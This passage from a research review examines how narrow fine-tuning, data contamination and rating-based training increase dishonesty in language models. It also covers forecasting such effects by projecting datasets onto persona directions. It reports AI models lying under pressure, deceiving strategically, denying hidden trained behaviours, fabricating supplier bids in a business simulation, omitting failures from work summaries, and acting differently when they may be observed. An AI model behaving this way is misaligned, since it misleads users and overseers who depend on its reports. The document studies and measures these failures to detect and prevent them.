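| Qwen2.5-7B | Finance | 58.8 | 64.2 | 24.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Law | 58.8 | 65.7 | 26.6 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Finance | 32.1 | 39.1 | 20.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Law | 32.1 | 39.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |

Fine-tuning on wrong answers lowered honesty by 18 to 49 points compared with fine-tuning on correct answers in the same domain. Correct answers slightly raised honesty, so the fall must come from the errors and not from fine-tuning on finance or law as such. This is the best evidence that narrow training can make a model lie more. However, Hu and colleagues write that they compared answers under pressure with the model's belief "or the ground truth", so some of the lies they counted may be mistakes.

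The results for code, mathematics and medicine are less consistent. In Llama, training on severely wrong answers tended to lower honesty. The model scored 34.3 on provided facts after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after correct mathematics. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.3 after training on insecure code and 43.1 after secure code, so the harmless data reduced honesty more. Insecure code was also one of the weaker causes of broad misalignment in open models.

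On the statistics questions, almost any fine-tuning lowered honesty. Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell from 50.0 to between 9.4 and 14.6 after training on correct answers, and to between 2.1 and 9.4 after training on wrong ones. The wrong answers can't explain most of the drop, because training on correct answers also caused a large one. MASK often pressures models by effectively instructing them to mislead, and fine-tuning may make them less likely to refuse. If so, the lower scores partly reflect a greater willingness to follow instructions.

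The disinformation scores sometimes moved the opposite way, toward honesty. Qwen3-32B rose from 28.0 before training to 75.2 after training on correct medical answers and 100.0 after training on severely wrong ones. It seems unlikely that bad medical advice stopped the model from writing disinformation. MASK counts only clear contradictions of a consistent belief as lies, and training may have changed the style or consistency of the answers so that fewer of them qualified.

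DeceptionBench shows a smaller effect. The percentages of deceptive responses were:

| Model | Domain | Correct answers | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 24.7 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 24.0 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medicine | 22.2 | 29.4 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 20.0 | 25.6 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 21.7 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
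| Qwen2.5-7B | Medicine | 17.8 | 15.6 | 22.8 |

Ten of the 12 models trained on bad data were more deceptive than the matching model trained on good data. But the test has only 180 questions, so each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and most of the individual gaps could be noise. Good data also lowered Llama's rate from the 26.9% it had before training, which accounts for part of the difference. The rise after severely wrong medical advice is large enough to take seriously, but overall the test gives only modest evidence that narrow training makes models dishonest.

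### One bad answer in a hundred

Developers rarely train on nothing but wrong answers. It is more likely that a few bad examples slip into an otherwise ordinary dataset. To imitate this, Hu and colleagues took 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of general requests and answers, and mixed in bad medical advice. At 1%, this means about 100 bad answers. Llama-3.1-8B then had these honesty scores:

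| Share of bad advice | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| 0% | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| 1% | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 |
| 5% | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
| 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

Mixing 1% bad advice into the training data lowered honesty by about 12 points on provided facts and 14 points on disinformation, compared with training on clean data, and made no difference on statistics. This comparison isolates the effect of the bad examples. Honesty on provided facts was still slightly higher than before training, so a developer who tested the model only before and after training would have missed the harm. Hu and colleagues' text, however, describes a decline of 8% at this level.

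Qwen2.5-7B was more sensitive. With 1% bad advice in the training data, its honesty score on provided facts was, in relative terms, a quarter lower than before training and over 30% lower than after training on clean data. Standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding wouldn't have revealed the problem, since scores hardly changed in either model even with 5% to 20% bad advice.

DeceptionBench again gave weaker results. Qwen2.5-7B's deception rate rose from 18.9% after training on clean data to 26.3% when 20% of the data was bad advice. Llama's rate was lower with 5% bad advice than with none, rose clearly only at 30%, and fell back at 50%.

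*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on four larger open models with 27 to 235 billion parameters. The two studies share some researchers and use the same data, so the second is more an extension of the first than an independent check. Training on code, mathematics or medical advice that contained errors raised the rates of dishonesty and deception in all four models. Subtle errors often raised the rates as much as severe ones, and in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, subtle errors in code and mathematics sometimes raised them more.

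Liu and colleagues also lowered the share of bad medical advice in steps from 50% to 1% to test whether cleaning the data would solve the problem. Dishonesty fell as the share shrank, but at 1% the rate of lies on provided facts was still about 30 points above its starting level in Qwen3-235B and about 24 points above it in Seed-OSS-36B.

These rises are relative to the model before any fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' Llama runs, fine-tuning on clean Alpaca data alone raised honesty on provided facts by 15 points. The figures for the larger models therefore understate the effect of the bad advice if clean data also raised honesty in those models, and overstate it if clean data lowered honesty.

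Contamination of 1% is far below the 25% bad health advice at which Wang and colleagues first saw misaligned answers in GPT-4o. Honesty under pressure may therefore deteriorate well before a model sounds malicious, and the standard misalignment questions could fail to detect it.

The two measures also differ in sensitivity, which may explain part of this gap. An ordinary model gives almost no misaligned answers, and a slight change in disposition may not push any answer below the judge's threshold. The same model already lies in about half of MASK's situations, so many of its answers may be close to switching between lying and not lying. Nobody has yet varied the contamination level in a single model while recording both measures.

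### Users who reward agreement

All of these datasets contain deliberate errors. Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model could become dishonest by learning from its own conversations. They set up 50 therapy scenarios, such as one about a recovering alcoholic who badly wants a drink after work. Llama-3.1-8B played the therapist and GPT-4o-mini played the users. Some users were benign, while others had biased views and could reward the therapist for supporting them.

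After each conversation, the user rated the therapist's answers. The researchers collected about 20,000 conversations and fine-tuned Llama on the 10,000 highest-rated. A variant called KTO also used the 10,000 lowest-rated conversations as examples to avoid.

The fine-tuned model was deceptive on 27.9% of DeceptionBench questions when none of the users were biased. The rate was 30.5% when 10% of users were biased, 28.8% at 20%, 33.5% at 50% and 36.5% at 100%. Hu and colleagues emphasise the rise at 10%, but it amounts to about five answers and partly disappears at 20%. The larger rises at 50% and 100% are more convincing.

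On MASK, the changes were also small when few users were biased. With 5% of users biased, honesty on provided facts fell from 47.8 to 44.9 with ordinary fine-tuning and from 48.0 to 41.4 with KTO. Liu and colleagues also found that training on conversations that biased users preferred consistently produced more lies than training on those that normal users preferred, though in their runs ordinary fine-tuning did more harm than KTO.

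These experiments matter because nobody wrote false or malicious answers for the model to copy. A company that trains on user ratings could do something similar by accident. But simulated users are probably more uniform than real people, and training a model to please therapy clients teaches sycophancy fairly directly. An effect on honesty is therefore less surprising here than after training on wrong answers about law.

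### Honesty and misalignment can come apart

A model's misalignment rate may be a poor guide to how much it lies, which would suggest that emergent misalignment is not a single disposition. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Its misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 40.7%, while its honesty score over all six kinds of MASK situation fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

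The model became more dishonest as well as more misaligned, but the increase in misalignment was much larger. Before fine-tuning, it almost never gave a misaligned answer, though it was already dishonest in nearly half of MASK's situations. Fine-tuning added a large amount of hostility and bad advice, and made the model lie somewhat more. This result comes from one model and one dataset, without a matching run on good financial advice, so some of the ten-point fall in honesty could be a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

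Herbster and colleagues then tried to restore honesty by steering with an honesty vector extracted from the original model. To extract it, they used 50 scenarios in which an assistant had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and a user then asked about it. The honest and dishonest system prompts were identical except for a final instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They fit a logistic regression to the model's activations to get the direction v and a boundary m between honest and dishonest projections.

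Their two steering methods leave a token's activation h alone if its projection p is above m. Otherwise they replace it with one of these:

h + (s − p)v, which moves the projection to a fixed honest target s

h + 2α(m − p)v, which reflects the projection across the boundary when α = 1

For example, if m is 1 and p is −2, a reflection adds 6 and moves the projection to 4. Tokens already on the honest side don't change, which should do less damage than adding the same vector to every token.

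Steering the misaligned model raised its MASK score to 79.4% with the fixed target and 74.6% with the reflection method, compared with 56.3% for the original model. But 24.2% and 20.8% of the steered model's answers, respectively, were still misaligned. Steering removed only about half of the misalignment even though it made the model more honest than the original, so much of the model's bad behaviour doesn't seem to depend on dishonesty.

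That fits Domingues and colleagues' finding that the standard misalignment rate predicts deception poorly. A high rate is a reason to test for lying but can't replace the test, even when the model was trained on answers it disbelieves.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment "does not rotate the honesty direction", since steering with a vector from the original model still worked. The old direction therefore remains usable, which would help a developer who has a trusted earlier copy of a model, but the result doesn't show that the direction stayed exactly the same. Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probes did seem to change direction after emergent misalignment in the same type of model.

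It also doesn't show that training made the model dishonest by moving its activations along this direction. The same vector raised MASK honesty in the original model from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%, so it increases honesty with or without fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues don't report how far fine-tuning shifted the activations along the vector. That measurement would connect the rise in lying to the activation shifts described earlier.

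The honesty vector did work on a different kind of trained dishonesty. AuditBench is a set of models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. An automated investigator found the behaviour in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, and in 83% to 91% with the vector. However, steering also lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge test, from 82.2 to 65.8 with the fixed-target method and to 78.9 with the reflection method. The drop with the reflection method is small, so the gain in honesty doesn't come simply from damaging the model.

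### Dishonesty in pursuit of a goal

Strategic deception usually means misleading people repeatedly to reach a goal, which is more worrying than giving in to pressure once. DeceptionBench has a strategic deception category, and 11 of Hu and colleagues' 12 models trained on bad data scored higher on it than the matching model trained on good data. Llama's deception rate was 23.7% after training on secure code and 43.2% after training on subtly insecure code. The category has only about 45 questions, though, and in each one the prompt supplies the situation. The results suggest that narrow training makes models more likely to mislead when a prompt gives them a motive, but they don't show a model forming a deceptive plan and pursuing it over time.

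The closest example comes from a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. It did well on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, but showed misaligned behaviour while doing so. In the simulation, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and its score is the final bank balance. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, part of Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that "this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8.

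Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour in Opus 4.8, but the new model was worse at business:

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 final balance | Opus 4.8 final balance |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the loss to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents. Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads during a task. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects that dropping the training on adversarial agents caused this. Anthropic reports the greater vulnerability but doesn't attribute it to that change.

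This case is valuable because the training had a legitimate commercial purpose and gave no obvious reason to expect dishonesty. But negotiation rewards bluffing, and a model that learns to distrust other agents may also learn to mislead them. The training covered a set of business skills, so it was probably broader than the datasets in the experiments above. Training on one kind of task had an unwanted effect on honesty here, but this is not a clean case of emergent misalignment.

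There is little public evidence for the cause. Where Anthropic describes removing this training, it doesn't give rates of dishonesty with and without the training or explain how it traced the behaviour. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on MASK and was several times less likely to leave important failures out of a summary of its coding work. Both results fit the explanation, but the two models may differ in many other ways. Opus 4.8 also scored about the same on MASK as the older Opus 4.5, and worse than the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

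The simulation's goal matters too. BusinessDay reported that the earlier Opus 4.6 had also beaten its competitors by lying, after it was told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In August 2026 the later Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it was working on training to improve business ability while keeping the model ethical. The Opus 5 result suggests that this is hard, but it doesn't show whether the fabricated bids resulted from training, the instruction to pursue profit or greater ability.

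Tests may also understate how dishonest a capable model is, because the model may recognise them as tests. Anthropic steered Opus 4.8 away from three directions associated with being under test or observation, and unprompted deception increased across 200 simulated scenarios. Steering along unrelated directions also increased deception, but by less, and all the steering lowered output quality, so the evidence is tentative.

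While training Opus 4.8, Anthropic looked for dishonesty in the model's activations, using sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking to flag conversations for review. Anthropic separately investigated conversations already flagged for concerning behaviour and found what it calls "knowing dishonesty", where the activations indicated that the model represented its output as wrong. In one case, a feature for missing attachments was active while the model described an image that nobody had attached. Anthropic adds that such dishonesty was not necessarily strategic.

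These measurements don't cover the business training that Anthropic removed, and Anthropic reports no activation shift or projection for it. There is therefore no public evidence on whether that training moved Opus 4.7 along a dishonesty direction, or whether projecting the training data would have given any warning.

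## Forecasting the effect of a dataset by projecting it onto a direction

A developer who wants a warning before training can calculate the projection difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced along with persona vectors. It compares the answers in the training data with the answers the original model would have given. The calculation requires only the model, the data and a direction for the trait in question, though the developer may not have the direction yet.

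### The calculation

Each training example has a prompt x and an answer y. The developer has the original model write its own answer y′ to the same prompt. The model then reads both answers, and the developer averages its activations over the tokens of each answer at a chosen layer. If these averages are a(x, y) and a(x, y′), the example's score is:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the direction, with length one. The projection difference of a whole dataset is the average score of its examples.

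Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the activation on the training answer is (2, 1) and the activation on the model's own answer is (1, 0.5). The projections onto v are 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 for the training answer and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for the model's own answer, so the score is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. Training on this example should push the model along v.

Suppose the activation on the model's own answer is also (2, 1). The raw projection of the training answer is still 2.0, but the score is 0 because the model already answers this way and has nothing to learn along v. If v stood for sycophancy, a developer who looked only at the raw projection would blame the dataset for sycophantic answers that the model already gave.

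Kowal and colleagues also tested the Vector Filter, a score that uses only v · a(x, y) and so saves the time needed to generate the model's own answers. In one experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues subtracted the projection of a matched dataset with true answers instead of the projection of the model's own answers. This should cancel much of the effect of subject and format, but it requires producing the matched data.

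A developer could use these scores to rank the examples within a dataset and decide which to remove, to rank whole datasets by risk, or to predict a rate, such as how often the trained model will lie. Evidence that the scores work for one use doesn't show that they work for the others. Examples in one dataset usually share a subject and a format, while two datasets can differ in both. Predicting a rate also requires converting a distance in activation space into a percentage.

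### Derivation from influence functions

Kowal and colleagues derive the projection difference from influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The trained weights θ minimise the average loss over the dataset. Giving an example z a little extra weight, ε, moves that minimum. The gradient of the total loss is zero at any minimum, and differentiating this condition with respect to ε gives:

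dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. If the model had a single weight, with a gradient of 4 and a curvature of 2, the weight would change by −2 per unit of ε.

If φ is any quantity that depends smoothly on the weights, the chain rule gives the example's influence on it:

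influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Researchers typically let φ be the loss on one test answer, but the examples with the most influence on one answer often share its wording rather than the behaviour of interest. Kowal and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model's answer that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The researchers then let φ be the projection of the test activation onto an "evil" persona vector, a method they call Concept Influence. This traced the same answer to features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

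The projection difference is a simplified version of Concept Influence. Let J be the matrix describing how the activation on the test prompt changes with each weight, K the same matrix for the training example, and g the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Three approximations reduce Concept Influence to the formula above. Two of them replace a matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged.

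| Approximation | Formula that remains |
|---|---|
| None | −vᵀJH⁻¹Kᵀg |
| Set H to the identity | −vᵀMg, where M = JKᵀ |
| Set M to the identity | −v · g |
| Replace −g with an activation difference | v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] |

The table keeps the minus sign that Kowal and colleagues drop partway through, so a positive score means the example pushes the model along the direction.

### What the approximations could break

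Setting the Hessian to the identity treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. Suppose two parameters both have a gradient of 1, but the curvature is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other. The full formula changes them by −0.1 and −10, and the approximation changes both by −1. The Hessian also depends on the rest of the dataset. If hundreds of examples already teach the same thing, giving one of them extra weight should have little effect, but the approximation still gives each its full score. Kowal and colleagues note that other researchers have had mixed results with this approximation.

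The matrix M, called the cross-input kernel, describes how a weight change that shifts the activations on a training prompt carries over to a different prompt. Setting M to the identity assumes that the shift carries over completely, so the test prompt drops out of the formula. This is a strong assumption for emergent misalignment, where a developer most wants to know whether what a model learns from medical questions will spread to other subjects. In the toy case, the score would still be 1.0 if only a tenth of the shift carried over to unrelated questions, even though the effect on them would be 0.1.

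M also depends on which weights training can change, so this step removes the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning from the forecast. M can also turn a push at right angles to v into movement along v, which the projection would miss. Keeping the gradients doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Nadaf's first-step measure keeps them but gave harmless chat a higher risk rating than insecure code.

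The last approximation replaces a gradient with a difference between two activations. The gradient shows how the activations would have to move to make the training answer more probable, while the difference shows how they vary with the answer the model has just read. The two may often point the same way, and Kowal and colleagues present the relation as approximate. But a model that has just read a lie may not be in the state in which it would write one. The difference also reflects any change in length or tone, and it depends on which answer the model happened to generate. If the model already assigns a fairly high probability to the training answer but generated another one, the gradient may be small and the difference large.

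Influence functions also assume that the loss has a single minimum and that the weights have reached it. Neither is true of a language model after one pass through a small dataset. And a forecast has to use the original model's activations, because the trained model doesn't exist yet. The derivation gives a reason to expect the projection difference to work when the data resemble the test questions and training changes the model only a little. Experiments are needed to show how well it works in other cases.

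### Ranking examples

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by filtering data and retraining. They used four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad. The bad halves contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, and a judge model scored the results from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy.

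They ranked the examples using ordinary influence functions, Concept Influence, projection difference and the Vector Filter. For each ranking, they removed examples from the top or the bottom and retrained on the rest. If a ranking is good, removing the top examples should weaken the trait and removing the bottom ones should strengthen it.

Removing the highest-scoring examples generally lowered the trait a lot. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. Training Qwen on the full insecure-code dataset gave it an evil score of about 1, while training it on a subset of examples chosen by their scores gave it an evil score about ten times higher. A mixed dataset can therefore have a mild effect overall but contain examples that would do much more harm on their own.

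For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The two projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice but did much worse on mathematics, where the Vector Filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples. The projection difference did better than the Vector Filter but was less reliable than the gradient-based methods.

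Setting M to the identity could explain the failure on mathematics, because school mathematics is far from the questions that test for evil. The choice of direction may also be a cause, since a wrong sum doesn't look evil, and a direction for falsity or dishonesty might have ranked these examples better. Kowal and colleagues tested only evil and sycophancy, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

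Projection did better on sycophancy. In Qwen, the projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and was the best method on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting the projection of its own answers picks out the examples that would make it more so, as in the second toy case. In Llama, the methods that use a persona vector beat ordinary influence functions for both traits. Insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama, so that dataset had no effect to trace.

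These tests were fairly easy in one respect, because half of each dataset was bad by design and a method could do well just by separating bad answers from good ones. An ordinary content filter can often do that for dangerous medical advice, and the main comparison includes only the four attribution methods, with no such filter. However, the bad examples varied in how harmful they were, and the rankings seem to reflect some of that variation too.

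The projection methods are much cheaper. Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Needs the fine-tuned model |
|---|---:|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 | No |
| Projection difference | 142 | No |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | Yes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Yes |

At these speeds, a dataset of 6,000 examples would take about 6 minutes with the Vector Filter, 14 minutes with the projection difference and 2 hours with Concept Influence. The real gap is larger, because the times for the gradient methods leave out inverting the Hessian. For forecasting, the last column matters more than speed. Only the projection methods can run before fine-tuning, because the gradient methods used answers from the fine-tuned model and so explain what training has already done.

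### Filtering real data

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. They trained Qwen2-7B, a base model, on the English conversations. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100.

They then ranked the conversations by their estimated contribution to evil and trained only on the safest ones. The Vector Filter did best. A model trained on the 5% of the data it ranked safest scored 67 on instructions, the same as a model trained on the full dataset, and only 0.8 on evil.

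This is a more realistic test than the half-bad datasets, and the result is useful for a method that takes about a minute per 1,000 examples. But the effect is small, only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Evil also tended to rise with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data. Comparing the result with a random 5% would show how much the ranking contributed.

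Surprisingly, the crudest method worked best. A base model hasn't learned to answer as an assistant, so its own answers may be poor and variable, and subtracting their projection could add noise without removing much that matters. If so, the projection difference should be more useful for chat-trained models, the kind developers usually fine-tune.

### When no small set of examples is to blame

Filtering works only if a limited number of examples carry the unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a case in preference training where this does not seem to hold. Each example in preference training pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

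The study used a ranking method by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri that closely resembles projection difference. For each example, the method subtracts the activation on the rejected answer from the activation on the preferred one. The direction is the change in the model's average activation from before to after preference training, so calculating it requires a completed training run. In Xiao and Aranguri's original work, removing the top 30,000 examples reduced an unwanted behaviour by 63%. In the later study, removing 60,000 examples did not reduce sycophancy. The researchers conclude that the behaviour was spread thinly across the data.

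A weak signal spread across a whole dataset makes filtering harder, but not necessarily forecasting. Suppose 1,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000 have a score of 10 and the rest have a score of 0. The average is 0.1, and removing the 1% of examples with high scores removes the signal. If every example instead has a score of 0.1, the average is the same but filtering is useless because no example stands out. The projection difference would be the same for both datasets, so it would forecast the same shift. This forecast can be right for both only if many small effects add up in training the way they do in an average.

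### Ranking whole datasets

Later papers describe the original evidence for persona vectors favourably but don't give numbers. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Runjin Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifted a model along a persona vector and how much of the trait it then showed. This correlation uses activations from after training, so it doesn't show that a projection made beforehand is accurate. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say Chen's team also proposed projecting training data to flag suspicious datasets. Kowal and colleagues go further, saying the team demonstrated that persona vectors can identify data that will cause a trait.

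Wang and colleagues tested another way of predicting a dataset's effect from the original model. They steered GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature and measured whether its loss on each dataset changed. As in Drake and Eberstadt's loss test, a lower loss means the persona helps the model fit the data.

This test is closely related to the derivation above. When researchers add a small multiple c of a direction v to the activations, the loss changes by about:

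change in loss ≈ c(v · g)

If v · g is −0.2 and c is 1, the loss falls by about 0.2. The fall in loss per unit of steering is −v · g, the formula in the third row of the table of approximations. The steering test therefore doesn't replace the gradient with an activation difference, and the model doesn't have to generate its own answers. The test still assumes that what the model learns will carry over to other prompts.

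Steering lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Wang and colleagues used the change in loss to predict whether data were correct or incorrect. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.82 for individual prompts and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000 prompts. Averaging helps because the peculiarities of single prompts partly cancel out, which is a reason to expect better forecasts for datasets than for individual examples.

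These figures aren't directly comparable with AUROC scores. On this measure, random guessing would get a score roughly equal to the share of incorrect items in the test. If the test included all three versions of each advice dataset, that share would be two-thirds, and 0.82 would be a moderate improvement on chance.

The test also predicts whether advice is correct rather than how misaligned a model will become. These predictions nearly coincide here because only the incorrect advice caused misalignment. The team had also found the toxic persona using models trained on some of these same datasets. A stricter test would fix the direction before trying it on new kinds of data. Drake and Eberstadt's test on an untrained model separated insecure code from secure code only modestly.

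All these methods require someone to choose the direction in advance. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) widens the search by using sparse-autoencoder features to form hypotheses about what a dataset will teach. Single features can be too specific, so the paper groups features that tend to be active together and treats each group as a possible behaviour. It then tests these hypotheses in a real training run.

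### Predicting a rate

A projection difference of 1.0 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of bad answers. To predict the percentage from the projection, a developer would have to fine-tune a model on many datasets, record the projection and the resulting rate for each, and fit a curve. The curve might not be a straight line, because in Wang and colleagues' mixed datasets the toxic persona feature rose well before any misaligned answers appeared, so a moderate shift can correspond to a rate of zero. The curve would probably also change with the model and the training method.

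Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict rates without such a curve. They ran the original model on the training examples and averaged its activations at the last token, separately for each layer. They then asked the untrained model test questions while adding a multiple of this average, h, to its activations:

new activation = a + αh

The method forecasts that the trained model will show a behaviour as often as the steered model does. It doesn't require a named trait, because h contains whatever the training examples have in common. But it doesn't subtract the model's own answers, so h also contains much that the model wouldn't learn.

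They tested it on data that look harmless but change a model's preferences. One dataset, for example, makes a model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal, although the examples seem unrelated to pandas. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers naming each target were:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
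| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for the panda and the United Kingdom are good. The Reagan forecast is in the right direction but far too low, and the New York forecast is in the wrong direction. Training on a normal dataset also nearly eliminated answers naming New York, so their decline seems to be a side effect of fine-tuning. A forecast based on the content of the data can easily miss that kind of effect.

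The same study forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe responses after fine-tuning. The rate before training was 40.75%. After training on harmless instructions with no safety topics, it was 44.85%, but the forecast was 52.10%, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. The method did better on code. It forecast 45.05% for secure code, where the actual rate was 47.85%, and 44.85% for insecure code, where the actual rate was 45.40%.

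Even the good forecasts depend on the choice of α. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In the Reagan test, forecasts mostly rose as α went from 1 to 2, then fell at 3 as the text began to break down. A developer who doesn't know the true rate has no clear way to choose α. The method took about 450 seconds for the panda dataset, compared with 2,519 for training. But it can't yet replace a training run when the exact rate matters.

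Predicting whether a behaviour will increase is easier than predicting its rate. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests yes-or-no forecasts for 16 kinds of failure, including deception. The answer is yes if training raises the failure rate significantly and by more than harmless fine-tuning normally does, so a small but reliable rise counts the same as a very large one.

Their best forecaster has a language model read the dataset and rate how strongly it encourages misbehaviour, then combines the rating with other information available before training. It reached an AUROC of 0.801 across the failures tested. This forecaster covers deception, but it relies on reading the data rather than on a projection. Chen, Lee and colleagues point out that methods which need activations can't run on proprietary models, because outsiders can't see those models' activations.

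### Dishonesty projections and later deception

No published study seems to have projected a range of datasets onto a dishonesty direction and compared the results with how often the trained models lied. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues came closest, but they used a dishonesty persona vector and measured misalignment rather than lying.

The researchers had models rewrite each answer on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports three times, making it more wrong each time. A judge rated every answer for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the answers in each subject into five levels, which gave 20 datasets. Before training, they ran each dataset through the original Qwen3.6-27B and projected it onto eight persona vectors.

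Within each subject, the projections on dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) rose with wrongness, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. After training, the researchers asked the models 50 neutral questions and measured how far their activations had moved along the same eight vectors. The activations had moved furthest along the vectors for the same three traits, and they moved further after training on more wrong answers. The projections therefore predicted fairly well which traits would shift inside the model.

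The projections were less successful at forecasting behaviour. Across all 20 datasets, the correlation between projection and later misalignment was 0.78 for machiavellianism and 0.55 for overconfidence, but only 0.05 for dishonesty. No single threshold separated the risky datasets from the rest.

A dataset's projection can predict misalignment well within each subject but poorly across subjects. Suppose three mathematics datasets with projections of 1, 2 and 3 lead to misalignment rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and three trivia datasets with projections of 5, 6 and 7 lead to the same rates. The correlation is perfect within each subject but only 0.38 across all six datasets, because trivia has higher projections for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Subtracting the projection of correct answers on the same subject from each dataset's projection might remove some of the difference between subjects.

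The result for machiavellianism is encouraging, but machiavellianism is one of eight traits. A developer looking at datasets of false answers would probably have chosen dishonesty, which had almost no correlation with misalignment. The result needs to be repeated on new datasets, with the trait chosen in advance.

It also doesn't show that a dishonesty projection fails to predict dishonesty. Herbster and colleagues found that honesty and misalignment can change by very different amounts in the same model, so a dishonesty vector could predict lying well even if it predicts hostility badly.

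Hu and colleagues' datasets already provide much of the material for a direct test. Researchers could project them through the original models and check whether a larger projection difference predicts a larger fall in the MASK honesty score. The test should compare each wrong dataset with its correct counterpart and use both a dishonesty persona vector and a truthfulness probe. It should also include datasets with similar projections, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that such datasets can lead to different amounts of misalignment.

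## Datasets with similar projections and different effects

Two datasets can teach a model the same false fact, look equally harmless and have similar projections on persona vectors, yet misalign the model by different amounts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found this when they varied how the training answers presented the false fact. Misalignment correlated with how strongly the trained model still represented the true fact, which a developer can't measure until after training.

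### Training on five grades of wrongness

In the experiment on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, the model itself wrote the graded answers, starting with a system prompt that asked for an incorrect answer to each question. The researchers deleted the system prompts before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only ordinary questions and confident wrong answers. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, one answer in the mildest grade was Madrid, and one in the worst grade was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

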